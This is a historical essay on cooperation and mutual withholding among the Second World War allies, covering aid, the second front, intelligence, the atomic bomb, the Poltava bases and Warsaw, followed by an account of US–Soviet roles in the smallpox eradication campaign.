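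Roosevelt could have asked for concessions in return for aid, such as military information or promises about eastern Europe. He chose not to, because he thought bargaining would get in the way of helping the Soviet Union fight. In March 1942 he put its deliveries ahead of every other country's. He also excused Soviet officials from justifying their requests, though other recipients still had to justify theirs. An agreement that June committed the Soviet Union to freer trade after the war but put few constraints on it during the fighting.

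Roosevelt's main fear was that Stalin would make a separate peace with Germany. Russia had done so at Brest-Litovsk in 1918, and Stalin had already signed one pact with Hitler. Fancher (2024), in *The Red Warrior*, argues that Stalin noticed this fear and exploited it without openly threatening to leave the war. When Stalin declined to attend the Casablanca conference in January 1943, Roosevelt was worried enough to offer to send General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, to Moscow to reassure him, but Stalin refused that offer too.

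The Soviet Union stayed in the war, although the aid may not have been the reason. Fancher thinks American officials underestimated Stalin's determination to fight to the end.

Critics say Roosevelt gave up his best leverage and got no gratitude for it. According to a 1956 essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute, there was "no banking good will with the Soviet Union", which cooperated only where doing so would clearly help defeat Germany. Soviet officials gave little information in return for the supplies, and the generous terms did not make them easier to deal with after the war. The historian Sean McMeekin has argued that the United States should have sharply reduced or even stopped the aid in 1943. Fancher replies that unconditional aid was necessary during the war, and that Roosevelt's mistake was to believe it could also make Stalin more moderate afterward.

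The aid may not have given Roosevelt much leverage. In 1942 a threat to withhold it would not have been very convincing, since he feared a Soviet collapse more than anything Stalin might do with the supplies. After Stalingrad he could have withheld aid more safely, but Stalin also had less to fear from losing it, and Western commanders were still counting on a Soviet offensive to pin down German divisions when they landed in France. Roosevelt could probably have got more information in return for his trucks. It is much harder to believe that he could have secured a free Poland, since the Red Army, not the American army, was going to be there.

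### The second front

Stalin wanted a Western army in France even more than he wanted supplies, because it would draw German divisions away from the east. In April 1942 American and British leaders agreed to prepare for a full invasion in 1943, and for an emergency landing in 1942 in case the Soviet Union was about to collapse. In June, after talks with the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, they announced a "full understanding" on the urgent task of creating a second front in Europe in 1942, but Churchill had privately told Molotov that he could not promise one that year.

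In 1942, Britain and the United States decided to invade North Africa instead of France. Churchill went to Moscow in August to explain the decision, and Stalin protested in writing. According to the Library of Congress's *A Memo From Stalin*, the Western Allies considered a landing in France that year militarily unsound. Many American generals had wanted to land there as soon as possible, but the British had far more troops ready and remembered their losses in the trenches of the First World War.

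In 1943 the Western Allies landed in Sicily and Italy and again postponed the invasion of France. After they decided on the postponement in May, the Soviet government recalled its ambassadors from London and Washington. According to Siegelbaum's *The Strange Alliance*, Soviet leaders learned in October that the invasion would begin in May 1944. At Tehran a few weeks later, Churchill argued for further operations in the Mediterranean even if they delayed the landing. Stalin sided with the Americans against him, which settled the matter, and promised a Soviet offensive to coincide with the invasion. Allied troops landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944, almost three years after Germany had attacked the Soviet Union.

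By Harrison's figures, excess deaths over the whole war amounted to 15 percent of the Soviet Union's prewar population, 0.7 percent of Britain's and 0.2 percent of America's. Harrison describes the alliance as a division of labour in which the United States specialised in making machines and the Soviet Union in fighting. That made economic sense, but it also meant that the allies risked lives most readily where they were valued least. Truman later admitted that every foreign soldier who went into battle with American equipment reduced the danger to young Americans, and Soviet historians quoted him.

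Harrison thinks this bred resentment on both sides. The Americans and British disliked Soviet demands and ingratitude, while the Russians disliked being given goods in return for doing most of the dying. The Naval Institute essay adds that the West developed a "guilt complex" that put it on the defensive with Moscow. If so, the delay in France may help explain why Roosevelt was so reluctant to attach conditions to the trucks.

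Whether the delay counts as defection depends on why it happened. The Western allies withheld help that the Soviet Union badly needed and that they had led it to expect. But they had good military reasons, and they were already fighting Germany at sea, in the air and in the Mediterranean. Stalin could see that no army had landed in France, but he couldn't tell whether his allies were unable to land one or wanted to let the war weaken the Soviet Union. In 1939 he had hoped that the capitalist states would exhaust one another, so he readily suspected them of hoping that Germany and the Soviet Union would do the same.

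### Neutral towards Japan

The Soviet Union stayed out of the war with Japan for more than three and a half years after Pearl Harbor, keeping to the neutrality pact the two countries had signed in April 1941. It also resisted American proposals to bomb Japan from Soviet territory, as Drent recounts.

The United States benefited from this neutrality as well, because it kept the Pacific supply route open. Japan let Soviet ships, many provided by the Americans, carry American cargo past its islands to an army that was fighting Japan's ally Germany. The Germans complained, but Japan did not want a war with the Soviet Union either. Japanese patrols challenged 178 Soviet vessels in the strait north of Hokkaido and detained several, some for months. At first the shippers left out military goods to avoid provoking Japan, but from mid-1943 they sent those too. Drent reports only two Soviet ships lost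 to a submarine south of Japan, both freighters that an American submarine sank by mistake in February 1943.

If Stalin had fought Japan in 1941 or 1942, he would have faced enemies on two fronts and probably lost the route that carried almost half his aid. He promised at Tehran to join the war against Japan eventually and confirmed this at the Yalta conference in February 1945, as the US State Department's Office of the Historian recounts in *Wartime Conferences, 1941–1945*. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan that August, three months after Germany's surrender. Its reward included southern Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands. These were easier for its allies to offer than the Baltic states had been in 1939, because they belonged to Japan.

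## The wartime alliance: what was withheld and how it ended

American trucks helped the Red Army fight Germany and posed little danger to the United States afterwards. The allies were much less willing to share things that could shift the balance of power between them after the war, such as codebreaking methods, air bases and the atomic bomb. They held some of these back as early as 1941 and 1942, when Germany might still have won.

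### Trading intelligence

Bradley F. Smith (1996), in *Sharing Secrets with Stalin*, used newly declassified British and American files to show that the Soviet Union and its Western allies traded a great deal of intelligence. Historians had long assumed that they exchanged hardly any, or that all of it went to Moscow. According to a review in Publishers Weekly (1996), the Soviets supplied weather reports from Siberia and details of new German weapons, including the Tiger II tank and naval mines. They also passed on the positions of Japanese troops, although they were officially at peace with Japan.

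The historian Tim Bouverie repeated the older view on the podcast SpyCast (2026), saying that, as far as he knew, Stalin had shared "very little to none". Smith's evidence is stronger because he identified particular items that Moscow shared, but he had no access to Soviet military files, so he could not tell how much it withheld.

Britain's most valuable contribution came from Bletchley Park, its codebreaking centre, which was reading German messages enciphered on Enigma machines. Two days after the German invasion, the head of British intelligence, Stewart Menzies, asked whether he should send Stalin summaries of what these messages revealed. Churchill agreed, "providing no risks are run". Churchill's biographer Martin Gilbert (2011) recounts that the British told Soviet officials they had a well-placed source in Berlin who occasionally saw operational plans. Menzies refused to identify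 German units in detail, in case the Russians guessed the real source.

In September 1941 Britain sent Moscow nine warnings in five days about the coming German assault on the city. It also passed on the German plan to advance on Stalingrad and, before the battle of Kursk, a German assessment of the Soviet forces there. Gilbert says Soviet commanders acted on every such message. That is hard to believe, since the disguise made it difficult for them to judge how far to trust the messages. The disguise also failed to protect the secret, because John Cairncross, a Soviet agent at Bletchley Park, was giving Moscow actual decrypts by 1942.

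*Sigint Liaison with the Russians* (siginthistorian, 2022) describes how British and Soviet codebreakers also dealt with each other directly. In early 1942 a British officer in Moscow was authorised to teach the Russians to break German police ciphers, and he wanted in return German messages that Soviet stations had intercepted. The Russians began to stall that summer and suggested ending the exchange in November, during the battle of Stalingrad. The following spring they walked into a British naval listening station near Murmansk, sealed its transmitters and took some of its equipment. The British had also discovered that the Germans were reading high-level Russian ciphers, so anything Britain told Moscow might reach Berlin. Edward Travis, who ran Bletchley Park, would now consider an exchange only for a solid return, "as I am not now a believer in Russian cooperation".

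After the war, British codebreakers came to think their caution had contributed to the exchange's failure. Soviet specialists could see that the material they were offered was low-grade, and probably concluded that Britain either was hiding its best work or had none worth having. According to the blog, such exchanges succeed only when they are complete, as Britain's were with France, Poland and the United States. But Britain did not expect to compete with those countries as it did with the Soviet Union, so trust may explain both why Britain shared so openly with them and why those exchanges succeeded.

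Each side believed it was giving more than it got. *‘They treat us with scant respect’* (Folly, 2021) traces the response to a report that Rear-Admiral Geoffrey Miles, the head of Britain's military mission in Moscow, wrote at the end of 1942. Miles complained that the Soviets said almost nothing about their own forces, but he also reported a good exchange of information about the Germans. His superiors in London ignored the second point. In February 1943 they decided to end the "one-way traffic" by bargaining, and sent a more senior officer, General Giffard Martel, with a letter of introduction to Stalin. Martel got a visit to the front, but he soon lost access to senior commanders, and Britain gradually went back to accepting an unequal exchange. General Nikolai Dubinin, the chief Soviet liaison officer, complained for his part that the Red Army was doing all the fighting.

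Folly attributes much of the friction to wounded pride and daily irritations, such as visa delays and the treatment of British sailors ashore. Searle, in *Uneasy Intelligence Collaboration, Genuine Ill Will, with an Admixture of Ideology*, blames ideology on both sides. British officers had feared Bolshevism since 1917, and Soviet officers resented those who had taken part in the intervention against the revolution. But cooperation also rose and fell from month to month, which ideology alone cannot explain. Soviet officers became more forthcoming when Britain won at El Alamein in November 1942 and less so when its advance in North Africa slowed.

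The Western allies also spied on the Soviet Union. The official history of British intelligence says that Churchill ordered work on Soviet codes to stop in June 1941, but Richard Aldrich calls this untrue in his chapter *Friends and Allies*. The US Army began trying to read Soviet cables in 1943 and succeeded in 1946, according to the Department of Energy's *The VENONA Intercepts*.

### The atomic bomb

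The Manhattan Project, the American and British programme to build an atomic bomb, "deliberately and explicitly excluded" the Soviet Union from the beginning, according to The History Reader's *How Much Did Stalin Know?*. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Moscow about the project before the bomb was ready, hoping to prevent an arms race. They refused. Their agreement that September, which the Atomic Archive reproduces in *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), called for inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

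Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who went to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch of the bomb and key information on how to detonate it. American officials did not know about the leak. According to the project's internal history, written that year, prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out (Aftergood, 2014, *atom bomb espionage*).

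Soviet leaders were slow to use what they had stolen. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme, says that the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, suspected that the reports were disinformation meant to lure the Soviet Union into huge spending on a project with no future. Stalin gave his scientists whatever they asked for only after the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

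Truman, who had become president when Roosevelt died in April 1945, told Stalin about the bomb at the Potsdam conference on 24 July, eight days after the first test. By his own account, which the Office of the Historian reprints, he "casually mentioned" a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say it was atomic. Stalin replied that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. Truman thought Stalin had not understood, but the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note* points out that Stalin had learned of the project three years before Truman did. Marshal Georgy Zhukov later wrote that Stalin feigned indifference and then called for faster work on the Soviet bomb, according to *Zhukov, in Book Sold to British, Depicts Stalin at Potsdam Talks*.

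The secrecy did no harm to the war against Germany, because the Americans and British could build the bomb without Soviet help. It may have done harm afterwards. Holloway thinks Stalin took a harder line in negotiations to show that the bomb did not intimidate him, which helped break up the alliance. But he doubts telling Stalin earlier would have led to international control, since Stalin would still have wanted a bomb of his own. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Without its spies, it could probably have done so by 1951 or 1952.

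### American bombers in Ukraine

In 1944 the Americans and Soviets tried working side by side in an operation code-named Frantic. American bombers from Britain and Italy could not easily reach factories in the far east of Germany's territory and get home again. If they landed in the Soviet Union, they could refuel and bomb other targets on the way back. American commanders also hoped the operation would build trust and lead to bases in Siberia for attacks on Japan. The British declined to take part and considered it little more than a stunt.

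Stalin was reluctant to host the Americans. Soviet leaders remembered the foreign troops who had come during the revolution and feared that the Americans would be hard to remove, according to *Forgotten Bastards of the Eastern Front*, the Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute's interview with the historian Serhii Plokhy. Stalin agreed in principle after Roosevelt raised the plan at Tehran in November 1943, but operations did not begin until June 1944. The Soviets provided three airfields around Poltava in Ukraine, limited the permanent American staff to 1,200, and insisted on defending the airfields themselves.

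Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Poltava Debacle* (2011) reports that 130 bombers and 69 fighters set out from Italy on 2 June. Their commander had wanted to attack aircraft factories in Latvia and Poland, but the Soviets would approve only a Hungarian railway yard, which was just as close to Italy. Still, the crews got a warm welcome.

The second mission left England on 21 June with 114 bombers. A German reconnaissance aircraft followed them to Poltava and photographed the airfield, and the Soviets would not let American fighters intercept it. About 150 German bombers arrived soon after midnight. They attacked parked aircraft for almost two hours, destroying 43 American bombers and damaging 26 more, and set fire to 450,000 gallons of aviation fuel. Soviet gunners fired 28,000 rounds without shooting down any aircraft, and only four or five of the 40 fighters that were supposed to defend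 the base at night took off. The Soviets kept the American fighters on the ground throughout the attack. According to Plokhy (2019), American commanders called it their worst day since Pearl Harbor, though most of the dead were Soviet.

Four days later the Americans asked to bring in a squadron of their own night fighters. Soviet officials never refused outright, but delayed until the Americans dropped the request. No bombers used the bases in July.

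Relations between Soviet and American personnel in Ukraine had also soured. Plokhy worked from the files of the Soviet secret police and of SMERSH, the Red Army's counterintelligence service, which normally hunted German spies. In Ukraine, SMERSH officers watched their American allies and tried to stop them from mixing with Soviet soldiers and civilians. The files show that the secret police ordered a woman in Poltava to leave her boyfriend, the American airman Franklyn Holzman, who never knew why she had left him. The secret police also pressed some women to inform on the Americans.

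Plokhy thinks that Soviet leaders feared American ideas and wealth more than American bombs. He also thinks Stalin accepted the bases mainly to show that he could work with the West and so get a second front in France. In his view, once the second front opened, Stalin saw no reason to keep the bases, and the harassment was partly a signal that the Americans should leave. The timing fits, but the German raid came only 16 days after the Normandy landings, so it is hard to separate the effect of Stalin's reduced need for the bases from that of his embarrassment at failing to protect them.

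The bases did little for the war. Planners had expected 800 bomber flights a month, but only 958 reached their targets in the whole operation. The bombers could have reached all those targets without the Soviet bases, and Germany moved no fighters east in response. The failure is therefore better evidence of how well the allies could work together than of whether they could win. Plokhy calls Frantic the only real case of Soviet and Western forces cooperating in battle, which is a slight exaggeration, since Folly notes that British air units also operated from Soviet territory. But two larger British plans, for the Caucasus and the Arctic, collapsed after the Soviets objected to the number of support staff.

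### Warsaw

On 1 August 1944 the Polish Home Army, loyal to Poland's government in exile in London, rose against the Germans in Warsaw as the Red Army approached. The Soviet advance stopped short of the city. On 9 August Stalin promised the Polish prime minister that he would drop arms to the insurgents. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador, reported the promise in *Paraphrase of Embassy’s telegram no. 2923* (1944), but he soon sent worse news.

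American bombers could not fly from England to Warsaw and back, so they needed to land at the Frantic bases. When Harriman asked for permission, the deputy foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, said that his government did not wish to encourage "adventuristic actions" that might later be turned against it. Harriman replied that he was not asking the Soviets to take part, but Vyshinsky said that letting the aircraft land would amount to taking part, according to the telegram published by the Office of the Historian. Harriman concluded that the refusal rested on "ruthless political considerations" (Office of the Historian). LSE's *Molotov diary* (1944) records that he and the British ambassador appealed to Molotov on 17 August, but the appeal failed.

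Churchill then asked Roosevelt to consider landing planes on the Soviet airfields without formal consent (Office of the Historian), but Roosevelt did not take up the idea. Stalin finally agreed on 11 September to a single supply flight, and a week later 107 American bombers dropped 1,284 containers over the city. At most 288 reached the Poles, who by then held only small areas. The Soviets refused a second flight, and the insurgents surrendered on 2 October. Estimates of the Polish dead range from about 150,000 to 250,000.

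Historians disagree about whether the Red Army could have taken Warsaw in August, since it had outrun its supplies and the Germans had counterattacked. Stalin's refusal to let American aircraft use Soviet airfields is easier to judge, because the Americans would have flown the planes and taken most of the risk. Stalin wanted to decide who would govern Poland, and the Germans were destroying his main rivals there. The National WWII Museum cites Norman Davies, who thinks Stalin first waited to see what would happen, then dissociated himself from the exiled Polish leaders, and only then obstructed his allies.

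### Fears of a separate peace

Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in July 1941 not to make a separate peace with Germany, and the United States joined a wider pledge in January 1942. A year later Roosevelt announced that the allies would accept only unconditional surrender, partly to reassure Stalin that the West would not make a deal with Germany. Each side still worried that the other would make one.

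The worst quarrel came when victory was close. In March 1945 Karl Wolff, the senior SS general in Italy, met the American intelligence officer Allen Dulles in Switzerland to discuss surrendering the German forces in Italy. The Western allies told Moscow about the talks but refused to let Soviet officers join, saying that the talks were only preliminary and that the Soviets could attend the surrender itself. Molotov accused them of negotiating "behind the backs of the Soviet Union", and Stalin complained that Germany had used the talks to move three divisions from Italy to the eastern front. Roosevelt answered that the last of the three had left more than two weeks before anyone mentioned surrender.

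In early April Stalin went further and claimed that the Germans had agreed to open the western front in return for easier peace terms. Roosevelt replied that he bitterly resented such "vile misrepresentations". There was no such deal, but Stalin could see that German troops were surrendering in large numbers in the west while fighting desperately in the east. They did this because they were terrified of Soviet captivity. Shortly before his death on 12 April, Roosevelt wrote to Stalin that the affair was a minor misunderstanding.

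Germany's last government tried to split the allies in May 1945 by offering to surrender only in the west. General Eisenhower, the Western commander, insisted that it surrender to all the allies and threatened to close his lines to fleeing German soldiers. The Germans gave in and signed, then signed again in Berlin because the Soviets demanded it.

At Potsdam in July, Stalin also told Truman that Japan had asked Moscow to help it negotiate peace, according to notes published by the Office of the Historian. He had little to lose by being honest, because he wanted the war to last until he could join it. The Americans also already knew about the request, because they had read the Japanese cables.

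### The race for German scientists

Before Germany surrendered, the Allies had started competing for its laboratories and their staff. In March 1945 about 600 American bombers wrecked a uranium-processing plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin, because the head of the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves, did not want the Red Army to capture it. In April an Anglo-American team removed about 1,100 tons of uranium ore from Stassfurt, which the Allies had already assigned to the Soviet occupation zone.

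Wernher von Braun, who had led development of Germany's V-2 rocket, surrendered to the Americans in May with many of his engineers. American troops also took parts for about 100 rockets from an underground factory at Nordhausen before handing the area over to the Soviets in July. In the programme that became known as Paperclip, the United States eventually brought over about 1,600 German specialists and overlooked or concealed the Nazi records of some.

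Soviet teams were looking for the same things. They found around 100 tons of uranium that the Americans had missed, and a leading Soviet bomb scientist thought this had saved the Soviet project about a year. The Soviets recruited some German scientists in 1945, and in October 1946 they rounded up more than 2,000 specialists in a single operation and sent them to the Soviet Union with their families.

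Even friendlier partners would have found it difficult to share rocket engineers, since each engineer could work in only one country at a time. Both sides could have used the same documents, but neither wanted the other to catch up.

### The end of Lend-Lease

On 12 May 1945, days after Germany's surrender, the United States suspended Lend-Lease to the Soviet Union. Officials applied the order so literally that they called back ships already at sea. Truman quickly reversed the recall, and supplies for the planned Soviet attack on Japan continued. Later that month Stalin told the American envoy Harry Hopkins that the manner of the cut had been "unfortunate and even brutal". Aid ended for good on 20 September, after Japan's defeat.

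Truman had some legal excuse for stopping the aid, since Congress had approved it for fighting a war and did not want it to pay for reconstruction. He also stopped aid to Britain that summer with very little warning, so the abruptness is weak evidence of hostility towards Moscow. Better evidence is that the United States lent Britain $3.75 billion in 1946 but made no comparable loan to the Soviet Union.

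Harrison recounts that Moscow asked the United States for a loan three times: for $1 billion in February 1944, $6 billion in January 1945 and $1 billion again that August. American officials said they had lost the last request while moving files. The two governments also failed to agree on easy credit for civilian equipment that the Soviet Union wanted to order for postwar use. Harrison blames both governments. Congress had lost patience with unconditional aid, and Soviet leaders bargained too hard because they expected a postwar slump to leave the Americans desperate for customers. The United States then asked for $1.3 billion for unused civilian goods, and the two sides settled for much less in 1972.

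### Did the alliance fail?

One of the airmen at Poltava wrote much later that the Cold War had started on the bases. Plokhy agrees that the bases exposed a conflict between two political cultures, one based on freedom and the other on tyranny and control. On this reading, the alliance was failing well before Germany surrendered, and victory only hid the failure. Glenn Infield, an earlier historian of Frantic, instead blamed American weakness and argued that Stalin learned from repeated concessions over the bases that he could push the United States around.

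The other reading is that the alliance served its purpose and ended when the threat did. None of its members made a separate peace. Eisenhower rejected Germany's offer to surrender only to the West, and Stalin kept his promise to attack Japan. On this reading, their cooperation counts as lasting. Roosevelt had hoped it would continue into peacetime, but Harriman thought Roosevelt realised before he died that it would not.

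The second reading fits the war against Germany better, because the allies' worst failures involved things they did not need to win. They could bomb Germany without Poltava, and they defeated it before the atomic bomb was ready. But a fading threat cannot explain everything they withheld, because the United States and Britain excluded the Soviets from the bomb project from the start, and the Soviets ended the codebreaking exchange while the Germans were in Stalingrad. Even when the danger was greatest, both sides were considering how the other might later use their secrets.

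Not everyone who depended on the alliance shared in its success. Britain had gone to war over Poland in 1939, and Polish forces had fought beside the Western allies ever since. In 1944 Stalin could let the Polish Home Army lose because Germany was going to be defeated anyway, and Churchill and Roosevelt would not risk a break with him to save it.

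## Smallpox eradication during the Cold War

The Soviet Union and its allies walked out of the World Health Organization (WHO) in the late 1940s, complaining that the United States had too much influence. They came back under Nikita Khrushchev, who wanted "peaceful coexistence" with the West. In May 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, went to Minneapolis for the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting where governments set the WHO's policy, and proposed that member states rid the world of smallpox.

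American and Soviet scientists were already working together on polio. *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017) recounts that in 1956 the two governments put the American virologist Albert Sabin in touch with two Soviet colleagues, Mikhail Chumakov and Anatoli Smorodintsev. The Soviet scientists visited Sabin's laboratory in Cincinnati, watched by a suspected KGB officer, and Sabin went to Moscow the same year. Within two years the Soviet Union had Sabin's virus strains. Chumakov made the vaccine in bulk, bypassed an obstructive health minister by going to the Kremlin, and tested it on millions of children. The Soviet Union gained a vaccine, and Sabin gained a huge trial that would have been hard to run in the United States, where people were already using Jonas Salk's vaccine. But this was a direct exchange between a few scientists, whereas smallpox eradication would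 need the help of almost every government.

### The Soviet proposal

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. Vaccination had largely ended the disease in Europe and North America by the 1950s, but about 60 percent of the world's people still lived where it circulated all the time.

Zhdanov began by complimenting the hosts with a line from Thomas Jefferson, who had predicted that future nations would know smallpox only from history. He then argued that a single global campaign would cost much less than having every smallpox-free country vaccinate its people indefinitely. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936 through compulsory vaccination, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year from neighbouring countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. He expected the campaign to take five years to bring smallpox close to zero and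 ten to eradicate it. To start the campaign, the Soviet Union offered 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which stayed potent in hot countries with little refrigeration.

The WHO's first director-general had proposed eradicating smallpox in 1953, but governments rejected the idea as unrealistic two years later. In *Re-assessing the Foundations*, Bhattacharya and Campani (2020) used unpublished WHO papers to show how carefully the Soviet government prepared a second proposal. It sent a draft to sympathetic WHO officials in March 1958, and its delegates openly admitted that they could not keep smallpox out of their own country. Other governments also wanted to welcome the Soviet Union back. In 1959 the assembly called for worldwide eradication but set aside no special funds.

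### Each power backs its own disease

The United States, the WHO's largest donor, was already paying for a campaign against malaria that had begun in 1955. According to *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela, 2010), the Soviet Union had no role in that campaign and suspected, with good reason, that it was meant to increase American influence in poor countries. American officials regarded smallpox eradication as a Soviet project. American delegates were conspicuously quiet when the assembly debated it in 1959, and officials preparing for Khrushchev's visit that September suggested inviting more Soviet support for malaria work instead.

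For several years the smallpox programme had between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field. Soviet delegates complained about this at every assembly.

Bhattacharya and Campani object to accounts that treat these years as wasted. India ran trial campaigns in each of its states and started a national programme in 1962. Burma was free of smallpox by 1966. They also note that an American delegate proposed spending $10 million of the WHO's budget on smallpox in 1963, which does not fit the usual picture of American indifference. The assembly rejected the proposal. These early campaigns proved that poor countries could eliminate the disease, and they gave advocates of eradication figures to support their case. But in 1967 smallpox was still endemic in 31 countries and territories, where it infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and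 killed 1.5 to 2 million of them.

### Johnson's decision

By the early 1960s malaria eradication was failing, partly because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT. American health officials began to see smallpox as an easier target. It had no animal host, almost everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, and a single vaccination gave long-lasting protection.

The opportunity to act on this came in 1965, which the United Nations had named International Cooperation Year. The Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries, and President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were looking for an inexpensive way to improve it. On 18 May Johnson announced that the United States was ready to work with other countries to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975".

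US money for smallpox eradication came through a measles programme. Donald Henderson, who ran disease surveillance at the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC), recalls in an interview, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), that the US aid agency planned to spend $7 million vaccinating children against measles in several West African countries. He thought this was a bad idea because measles vaccine cost $1.75 a dose and the countries could not afford to continue once the Americans left. Smallpox vaccine cost only a cent or two. Henderson and his colleagues proposed a joint campaign against both diseases in 18 countries, costing $35 million over five years, and were surprised when President Johnson approved all of it.

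Johnson presented the policy to the world as a way to rise above the Cold War, but at home one of his officials argued that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty" and defended this kind of aid as a way to win the Cold War.

The United States supported the campaign but opposed a larger WHO budget. In 1966 the director-general, Marcolino Candau, asked for $2.4 million for smallpox, which would raise the organisation's total budget by 16 percent. The United States and France tried to cap the budget below that, but developing countries outvoted them and the request narrowly passed. In an interview for the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Toynbee Coronavirus Series* (2020), Manela said the campaign went ahead because poorer countries voted for it, to a significant extent against the wishes of richer ones.

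Manela thinks Candau, who doubted that eradication would work, named a high price in the hope that rich countries would refuse. Henderson also remembered Candau as an opponent. But Isao Arita, who succeeded Henderson as head of the WHO's smallpox unit, remembered Candau defending the goal that January, so Candau's motive remains uncertain.

### Ten years of searching

The intensified programme began on 1 January 1967 with Henderson in charge. It aimed to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the people in every affected country. It also searched for outbreaks and sent teams to isolate the patients and vaccinate everyone around them. Each round of infection took 10 to 14 days to produce the next, so a team that arrived promptly could vaccinate people before the virus reached them.

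Tracing worked better than expected. West and Central Africa, which had some of the highest rates of smallpox in the world and some of the weakest health services, had no cases after June 1970. Brazil followed in 1971 and Indonesia in 1972. Bangladesh also got rid of the disease in 1970, but refugees brought it back after the war of independence.

In India, reports of cases passed slowly through several layers of officials and usually arrived too late to be useful. From 1973, about 130,000 health workers periodically searched every village, and eventually every house, completing each search within ten days. The first searches found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had been reporting none. India recorded its last case little more than 18 months later. Most people accepted vaccination willingly, but in South Asia some teams broke into houses and vaccinated people by force.

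The last natural outbreak occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Governments would stop vaccinating only if they believed the disease was gone, so the WHO sent independent scientists, deliberately including sceptics, to each formerly infected area at least two years after its last known case. Twenty-two commissions visited 63 countries, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly accepted their conclusion that smallpox no longer existed in nature.

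### Who gave what

The Soviet Union contributed mainly vaccine. It sent 1.4 billion doses directly to affected countries between 1958 and 1979, far more than the 25 million a year it had first offered, and almost 300 million through the WHO. The United States gave about 190 million doses, mainly to West and Central Africa. *40 Years without Smallpox*, by the Russian virologists Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov (2017), puts the Soviet total at more than 1.5 billion doses, sent to 45 countries. Manela estimates that the Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses the campaign used. But two billion is about what all donors gave, and it leaves out vaccine made in the affected regions, where laboratories were producing 250 million doses a year by 1971.

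The United States mostly gave money and people. It paid Henderson's salary throughout and sent more than 100 specialists. The WHO coordinated the work but could not order any government to take part. According to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980*, a chapter in the WHO's official history of the campaign, the organisation never had more than 150 professionals working on smallpox in any year, with no more than six at headquarters. They guided up to 150,000 workers, nearly all from the affected countries.

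Different accounts give very different totals for the cost, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $64 million | Gifts from governments and private donors, in cash and in kind, 1967–79 |
| $98 million | All international spending, including $34 million from the WHO's regular budget |
| About $300 million | International spending plus roughly $200 million spent by the affected countries |

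The smallest total appears in *Smallpox Eradication*, a study that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, produced with the Brookings Institution. Manela calls $98 million the programme's total cost, but it was only the international share. The affected countries' share is a rough estimate, based on good records from only four of them.

Figures for the American contribution differ too. The official history's table of donors, in *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, lists $25.0 million from the United States, $15.7 million from Sweden and $8.8 million from the Soviet Union. CSIS puts American spending at $32 million. The extra $7 million may be aid from before 1967, which the table leaves out, or part of America's regular dues to the WHO.

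The table also understates the Soviet contribution. Donors set their own values for the vaccine they gave, averaging $17 per thousand doses, but it cost $30 to $40 to make that much in an industrial country. At that cost, the 1.4 billion doses that the Soviet Union sent directly would have been worth between $42 million and $56 million. This suggests that the Soviet Union gave at least as much as the United States, although the comparison is inexact because the Soviet doses are counted from 1958 and the American figure starts in 1967.

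Neither superpower gave generously at the end of the campaign. In February 1976, when the only known smallpox in the world was in Ethiopia, Henderson warned that there was no money to continue work there beyond April or May. Sweden had already provided more than $9 million for the work in India from 1974, when it proved much harder than planned.

### A task with few secrets

Very little of what the smallpox campaign needed could have helped a rival in a later conflict, unlike most of what the allies withheld from each other during the Second World War.

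Smallpox vaccine was more than 150 years old and the easiest of the common vaccines to make. Leslie Collier, a scientist at the Lister Institute in Britain, had developed a practical way to freeze-dry it in the 1950s. Experts from five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, wrote a manual that explained each step of production and testing for any laboratory that wanted to make the vaccine. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands checked samples, so no country had to trust a rival's word or inspect its factories. From the late 1960s, most vaccinators used a forked needle that they could learn to handle in 15 minutes.

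Tracing outbreaks revealed even less about either superpower, because it took place in Africa, Asia and South America. The searchers needed to know who had a rash and whom that person had met. In Indonesia they got much of this information by showing schoolchildren a picture of a child with smallpox and asking whether they had seen anyone like that. The campaign's results were also easy to see, since a missed outbreak would soon produce more patients.

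The governments with something to hide were mostly those of affected countries. Officials in Somalia refused to report cases until they had become epidemics. Indonesia, by contrast, told the visiting commission in 1974 that it could go anywhere, read any record and question anyone. Most other countries later did the same.

Laboratory research was more sensitive. Scientists at the campaign's main research centres, in Moscow and Atlanta, analysed virus samples from the field. Lev Sandakhchiev, a leading Soviet virologist, recalled in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that each side suspected the other might use such research for weapons.

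### Quarrels settled in private

The first quarrel was over Henderson's appointment, because Soviet officials felt that eradication had been their idea and that a Russian should lead it. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) notes that Candau had insisted on an American, reportedly because he expected the programme to fail and wanted the United States to take the blame. Henderson needed Soviet vaccine and approached the head of the Soviet delegation, Dmitry Venediktov, with some apprehension. Venediktov replied that his government had "checked you out", had decided that Henderson was honest and a good scientist, and would support him fully. He could promise vaccine only one year at a time, but said that once a planned economy set a production quota, it was likely to be met every year.

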